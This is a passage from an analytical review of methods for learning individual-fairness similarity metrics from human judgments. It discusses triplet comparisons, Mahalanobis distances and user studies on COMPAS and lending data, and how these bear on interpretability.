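The frequency of the arbiter's mistakes indicates how much closer j is, so it replaces the numerical questions. But this also makes the scale of the metric depend on how careful the arbiter is. Suppose a hasty arbiter and a careful one have the same view of who is similar to whom. The hasty one makes more mistakes, so the model gives her smaller distances, and a lender who uses those distances has to treat applicants more alike. Olson and colleagues define individual fairness with an adjustable multiplier on the distances, which could correct for this, but somebody has to choose the multiplier.

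They also assume a particular form of metric, the Mahalanobis distance. If x and y are lists of p recorded features for two people, then

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ K (x − y)),

where the matrix K determines how much each feature, and each combination of features, counts. K has a low rank r, which means that only r combinations matter. This fits Ilvento's guess that arbiters judge by a few impressions, provided those impressions are weighted sums of the recorded features.

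Gradient descent could search for the K that makes the arbiter's answers most likely, but from a poor starting point it may not converge quickly or at all. The algorithm therefore has two stages:

1. For each person i, it treats i's comparisons as a tournament among the others, in which the more distant person wins. A random walk that tends to move towards winners spends more time on people far from i, which gives a rough estimate of all the distances. A matrix computation based on eigenvectors then turns these into a first estimate of K.
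2. Gradient descent improves this estimate. Near the true K the problem is well behaved, and the first stage provably lands close enough if there is enough data.

After T steps of gradient descent with n people, the error in K is at most a constant times e^(−T) + 1/n. This assumes that the arbiter answers a fixed share of all triplets, so the number of answers grows with the cube of n. Judging by the bound, halving the error takes twice as many people and eight times as many answers.

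The experiments had no human arbiters. For each dataset, Olson and colleagues drew a random K of rank 3, simulated the answers with the Bradley–Terry model, and included each triplet with probability one half. Their synthetic datasets have 120 people with 20 features each, which gives about 840,000 answers, far more than the 7,140 pairs of people or the 57 free parameters in K. Fewer answers might well be enough, but all the reported experiments use this rate. The real datasets, on subjects such as employment, credit card default and diabetes, supply the features but not the similarity judgments. So the experiments show that the algorithm can recover a metric within 200 steps when the metric and the answers both have the assumed form.

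Olson and colleagues then trained neural networks to be fair under the estimated metric and checked them against the true one. Their preferred measure is the ratio between a network's error on a person and its error on a similar person chosen to make it do badly. A ratio near 1 counts as fair. The ratios under the two metrics differ by at most 0.6% in the five main datasets and by 6.2% in an additional dataset on crime.

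The results are much worse for the original definition, which uses the largest ratio of a difference in treatment to a distance. In one synthetic dataset, this ratio is 13.6 under the estimated metric and 26.1 under the true one. Olson and colleagues reasonably attribute such gaps to the statistical instability of a maximum over all pairs, but the gaps still matter because individual fairness is concerned with the worst-treated pair.

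Compared with Ilvento's method, this one tolerates wrong answers, doesn't require numerical ones, and gives a formula that applies directly to new people. But it assumes a form for the metric, a model of the arbiter's mistakes, and well-behaved features. It also lacks Ilvento's one-sided guarantee, because an error in K can make a distance either too large or too small. Ilvento's correction would work here too, but only if the constant in the error bound were known.

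### Simpler questions

Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, fit Mahalanobis distances to simpler data. One method uses pairs that someone has marked as comparable or not, and assumes that closer pairs are more likely to be marked comparable. The other takes groups of comparable examples, finds the directions in which their members differ most, and ignores those directions.

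They tried both methods on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers and tend to pick up prejudices from text. They treated 1,200 popular baby names as comparable, on the grounds that software for screening résumés should treat all names alike. With either method, five of seven unwanted associations, such as one between European-American names and pleasant words, were no longer statistically significant.

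In a second experiment, on the incomes of 48,842 people, Mukherjee and colleagues labelled pairs by a rule instead of asking anyone. A man and a woman were comparable if both earned more than $50,000 or both earned less, and two people on different sides of that line were incomparable. Training a classifier with the learned metric reduced the gap between men's and women's true positive rates from 0.179 to 0.065, while balanced accuracy fell from 82.9% to 79.4%. But the rule bases similarity on existing pay, so if an employer underpays a woman, she can be incomparable to a man who does the same job.

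Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, use a judge closer to the oracle of "Abstracting Fairness". Their algorithm makes decisions in rounds, and a judge who, in Ilvento's paraphrase, "knows unfairness when she sees it" identifies the unfair ones. They too assume a Mahalanobis distance. Responding to actual decisions is probably more natural for the judge than rating similarity in the abstract, but some people may receive unfair decisions while the algorithm is learning.

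| What the judge assesses | Example | Used by | Main cost or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole classifier | Is this lending rule fair? | Dwork and colleagues | 2^n possible rules; each gives only distances of 0 and 1 |
| Violation | Which of these decisions are unfair? | Gillen and colleagues | Mahalanobis distance; mistakes may affect real people |
| Pair | Are Ana and Ben comparable? | Mukherjee and colleagues | Mahalanobis distance; someone must label the pairs |
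| Triplet | Is Ana more similar to Ben or to Carla? | Ilvento; Olson and colleagues | Many questions; either error-free answers and some numbers, or a Mahalanobis distance and a model of mistakes |
| Numerical distance | How far apart are Ana and Ben, from 0 to 1? | Ilvento | Hard to answer consistently |

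## Can people do the judge's job, and what follows for interpretability?

Dwork and colleagues describe interpretability, the property that lets people understand how a classifier reaches its decisions, as highly desired but poorly defined. "Abstracting Fairness" focuses on one purpose of interpretability, which is to let a person reject unfair classifiers. It claims that if interpretability allows a knowledgeable person to tell truly fair classifiers from truly unfair ones, then a procedure can extract from that person a measure of similarity between individuals.

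The theorems prove only that if someone can tell fair classifiers from unfair ones, that person can serve as an oracle and exhaustive search will succeed, using up to 2^n verdicts per context. The paper has no evidence on whether explanations give people this ability. Dwork and colleagues write only that recognizing unfairness on sight "seems to be a linchpin of interpretability".

The claim suggests a way to test interpretability. Suppose a vendor promises that its explanations make lending classifiers interpretable. An auditor could show a loan expert many classifiers with their explanations, infer from her verdicts which applicants she considers similar, and then ask her about some of the same applicants directly. If her verdicts imply that Ana and Ben are similar but she says they are very different, the explanations have probably misled her. The auditor needs the direct questions because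 every accepted classifier induces a metric, even if the expert accepts classifiers at random.

The claim also suggests that a lender who turns to interpretability to avoid a similarity metric still depends on one, because an expert who could judge every classifier would already have a rough metric in her head. But an auditor doesn't need to judge every classifier. Most of the 2^n classifiers are arbitrary lists of names that no explanation could summarize, and in practice she only has to judge the few rules that somebody proposes. For 300 applicants with seven recorded features, there are at most about 4,200 rules that approve everyone above or below a cutoff on one feature. At one a minute, an expert could judge them all in 70 hours. Her verdicts would show which of these simple rules she considers fair, but she might be unable to judge the remaining classifiers. Interpretability in the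 everyday sense may therefore require much less than a metric.

### Do explanations help people spot an unfair classifier?

They can do the opposite. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that Black male law graduates will fail the bar exam and all other law graduates will pass. Its accuracy is 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everyone will pass.

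Each of 83 participants reviewed eight candidates and the model's prediction for each. One group saw little more than the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those statistics plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All the extra information was correct, but none of it revealed the rule.

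Participants who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. On a seven-point scale, the group with the least information rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9, and the other two groups rated it at 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups, but nobody in any group worked out the rule.

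This is a poor test of an oracle because the participants saw only eight predictions, not the whole classifier. Correll and colleagues also designed the explanations to mislead and left out the feature-importance scores that would have revealed the rule. An honest explanation would have fit in one sentence, and most people would presumably have rejected the model after reading it.

Still, the result is a problem for the extraction procedure, which counts a classifier as fair if the expert accepts it in even one context. If contrived causal models sway experts the way irrelevant charts swayed these participants, T will include every classifier that can be made to look fair in some context.

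Other studies are more encouraging but further from the oracle's task. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) had 48 people make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations accompanied by information about their bias. It reports that this information made people's decisions fairer. But a random number generator simulated the explanations, and the study measured the fairness of people's own decisions, not their ability to recognize an unfair classifier. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) includes a small study in which people used explanations to look for bias in a hate-speech classifier's predictions, one example at a time. Some explanation methods helped more than others, and some performed very differently for people than for an automatic bias detector, so a method that works for the detector may not help a person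 find bias.

### Do people agree about who is similar?

Researchers have more often asked people about individuals, and most of these studies use data from COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending to help US judges decide on bail. The news organization ProPublica published COMPAS scores for 7,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, along with their criminal histories and whether they reoffended within two years.

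Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, asked ten annotators whether a risk assessment system should treat two defendants similarly. They judged 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.549 for one population and 0.512 for the other. If both answers were equally common, these values would mean that two annotators agreed on about three pairs in four. That is far from the perfect agreement in Ilvento's main results, but it suggests that people share some notion of similarity.

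Shah then fitted a metric to the majority's answers and asked 60 other people, 30 Black and 30 white, how far apart the risk scores of two similar defendants may be. Each judged 200 pairs from the defendant population matching their own race. The typical Black respondent accepted half of the gaps at about 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the typical white respondent at about 0.063. A stricter measure requires a respondent to accept at least 90% of the gaps below a cutoff. The median cutoff was 0.035 for Black respondents and 0.060 for white respondents. The confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.035 to 0.075, so the study does not establish that the two groups differ. Individuals varied more than the groups did, with the middle half of the white respondents ranging from 0.035 to 0.178.

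Even perfect answers to these questions would leave out much of what is needed to judge a whole classifier. Both people in each pair come from the same population, and as Shah points out, such comparisons allow a classifier to give everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in the other a score of 1.

We also learn little about decisions from knowing that score gaps are acceptable. In one of Shah's tests, a model's scores violated the respondents' typical limits in 22% of similar pairs. Moving every score nine tenths of the way towards 0.5 removed all the observed violations. But every score stayed on the same side of 0.5, so a court that detains everyone above 0.5 would detain the same people.

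### What does it cost to enforce people's answers?

In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020) showed each of 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of COMPAS defendants and asked whether the two defendants in each pair should be treated equally. The students saw race, age, sex and criminal history, but not whether the defendants had reoffended. For each student, an algorithm then searched for the most accurate classifier consistent with that student's answers.

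Without any fairness constraints, the best classifier was wrong 32% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. How much the constraints increased the error depended heavily on which student had chosen the pairs. When the predicted probabilities within a pair could differ by at most 0.3, the error rates for students who had chosen about 16 pairs spread over nearly 8 percentage points. For some students, the algorithm could do little better than mix the best classifier with random guesses, while for others it could remove much of the unfairness with almost no increase in error.

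The total number of pairs predicted a student's error rate better (correlation 0.69) than the number of pairs that conflicted with the actual outcomes by joining a defendant who reoffended with one who did not (0.49). Jung and colleagues conclude that the nature of the constraints matters, not just their number or their conflict with the outcomes.

The students chose 1,432 constraints, about 33 each. If each constraint is one pair, the average student wanted equal treatment in two thirds of the pairs. Someone who applied this standard consistently to the whole population would have to put at least two thirds of all defendants in a single class, and could accept only yes-or-no classifiers that give everyone in that class the same decision. This would leave a court with very little to decide. The students may not have been consistent, though, and Jung and colleagues deliberately did not require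 them to be.

Because the pairs were random, the study shows how much the loss of accuracy from enforcing fairness varied, not how often two students disagreed about the same pair. The students also weren't shown the resulting classifiers and asked whether they were fair, as an oracle would have to judge. Jung and colleagues caution that the students had no stake in COMPAS, and suggest asking inmates in a real application.

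### Is similarity the same as equal risk?

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, inferred similarity from risk ratings instead of asking about it directly. They had 20 people who had served on juries rate, on a five-point scale, the risk that each of 200 defendants would reoffend, and counted defendants with the same rating as similar. They then fitted Mahalanobis distances, the weighted distances that Olson and colleagues also use. The advantage of using ratings is that courts and companies already hold many of this kind.

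The fitted metrics matched the jurors' ratings significantly better than an ordinary unweighted distance did on pairs of comparisons not used for fitting. The gain was small on COMPAS's own scores. The unweighted distance got between 31% and 40% of comparisons wrong, depending on how clear-cut they were, and the best fitted metric reduced this error by 2 to 5 percentage points. That improvement is not much more than the reported uncertainty, although Wang and colleagues call it a large margin.

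The jurors also said whether they would grant bail. On average they granted it to 18.9% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but individual jurors ranged from 0% to 76.5%. This fits the idea that a metric should record who is alike and leave the decision open, since two jurors can agree about risk and disagree about bail. But it also means the ratings don't show which bail rules a juror would accept as fair. And if a juror overestimates the risk posed by Black defendants, the fitted metric will include that error in its measure of similarity.

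### Which features should count?

Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, tested whether seeing defendants' race, sex or age changes people's fairness judgments. They chose 14 pairs of Maryland defendants with very similar criminal histories, where a model had rated one defendant low-risk and the other high-risk. Each of 234 participants said whether the difference in ratings was fair. One group saw only the criminal histories, and each of the other groups also saw one demographic feature.

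| Information shown | Ratings of "fair" |
|---|---|
| Criminal history only | 54.0% |
| With race | 55.9% |
| With sex | 54.2% |
| With age | 58.5% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues still conclude, mainly for legal and moral reasons, that a similarity metric should consider age and sex but ignore race. For example, US courts scrutinize racial classifications most strictly, and a metric that includes race might treat two otherwise identical defendants as too different to compare.

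The last argument seems right but incomplete, because individual fairness originally used group membership for the opposite purpose, to recognize that people with different records can be alike. A metric that lets race bring two people closer, but never push them further apart, might satisfy both concerns.

The overall rate is more troubling for individual fairness. In 56% of all ratings, participants accepted opposite predictions for two defendants who were highly similar under the metric. Perhaps they thought one conviction was quite different from two, or perhaps they don't believe that similar people must get similar predictions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it suggests that an arbiter judging pair by pair could reject a metric that its designers consider reasonable.

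People's principles may also differ from their judgments of cases. Only 6% of Nguyen and colleagues' participants thought that a model should use race as an input. But when Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021), in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework*, asked online workers which of two hypothetical defendants deserved more lenience, the workers gave weight to race. The two questions differ enough that these results don't contradict each other, but an arbiter who says that race is irrelevant may still give it weight when judging cases.

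### Who should be an arbiter, and what if they disagree?

Ilvento expects arbiters to disagree, calls this "a feature, not a bug", and would worry about a system in which they never did. They may disagree because some know more about certain groups, because the data is wrong, or because society has no shared view of similarity for the task. For serious disagreements she recommends discussion, hoping that people will agree more easily about specific cases than about fairness in general. Shah's majority vote skips this step, so it hides the pairs Ilvento would want people to discuss.

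For small disagreements, she suggests learning a separate submetric from each arbiter and merging them. Suppose three arbiters put Ana and Ben at distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Taking the smallest distance satisfies all three, but it gives the strictest arbiter a veto, and each new arbiter can only make the rule stricter. With a large panel, the lender may have to treat almost everyone alike. Taking the largest distance lets the most permissive arbiter prevail. Choosing between them means deciding whose view counts, which can't be settled mathematically.

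Ilvento also doesn't say who should be an arbiter. She asks whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of them, and whether candidates should have to pass a test for bias, but leaves these questions to philosophy and public policy. Yaghini and colleagues, who used crowdsourcing themselves, warn against settling moral dilemmas by the average opinion of ordinary people. Ilvento does point out that separate submetrics let a regulator remove or add arbiters as opinions change. This is useful, but every new arbiter has to answer the full set of questions, about 1.5 million in the earlier example.

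Bias is harder to handle, because removing race from a file rarely removes every sign of it, and an arbiter sometimes needs to know it. Ilvento proposes asking the arbiter whether a sensitive feature should affect her answer. If she says no, other arbiters get the same question with that feature removed or changed, and a different answer may indicate bias. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found no significant effect of showing race. But the check can only reveal bias that disappears when the feature is removed. If all the arbiters distrust people from a certain neighbourhood, they will agree with one another on both versions of the question.

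Anchoring, the tendency to judge everything relative to the first thing one sees, is a particular problem for Ilvento's method, which asks thousands of questions about the same reference person. She acknowledges the problem and leaves it to future work on how to present the questions.

If arbiters agree but no algorithm can learn their judgments, even after the analyst tries other learning methods, Ilvento would consider leaving the decision to people. This is a sensible default, although people who decide without a metric can be as biased as the arbiters.

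Dwork and colleagues respond to all these difficulties by saying that their extraction procedure works on any expert, however imperfect, and that a better expert yields better metrics. So the procedure is robust only in that it faithfully returns the expert's view. If the expert accepted the bar exam model as fair, the procedure would return a metric in which a Black man and a white man with identical grades are entirely unlike.
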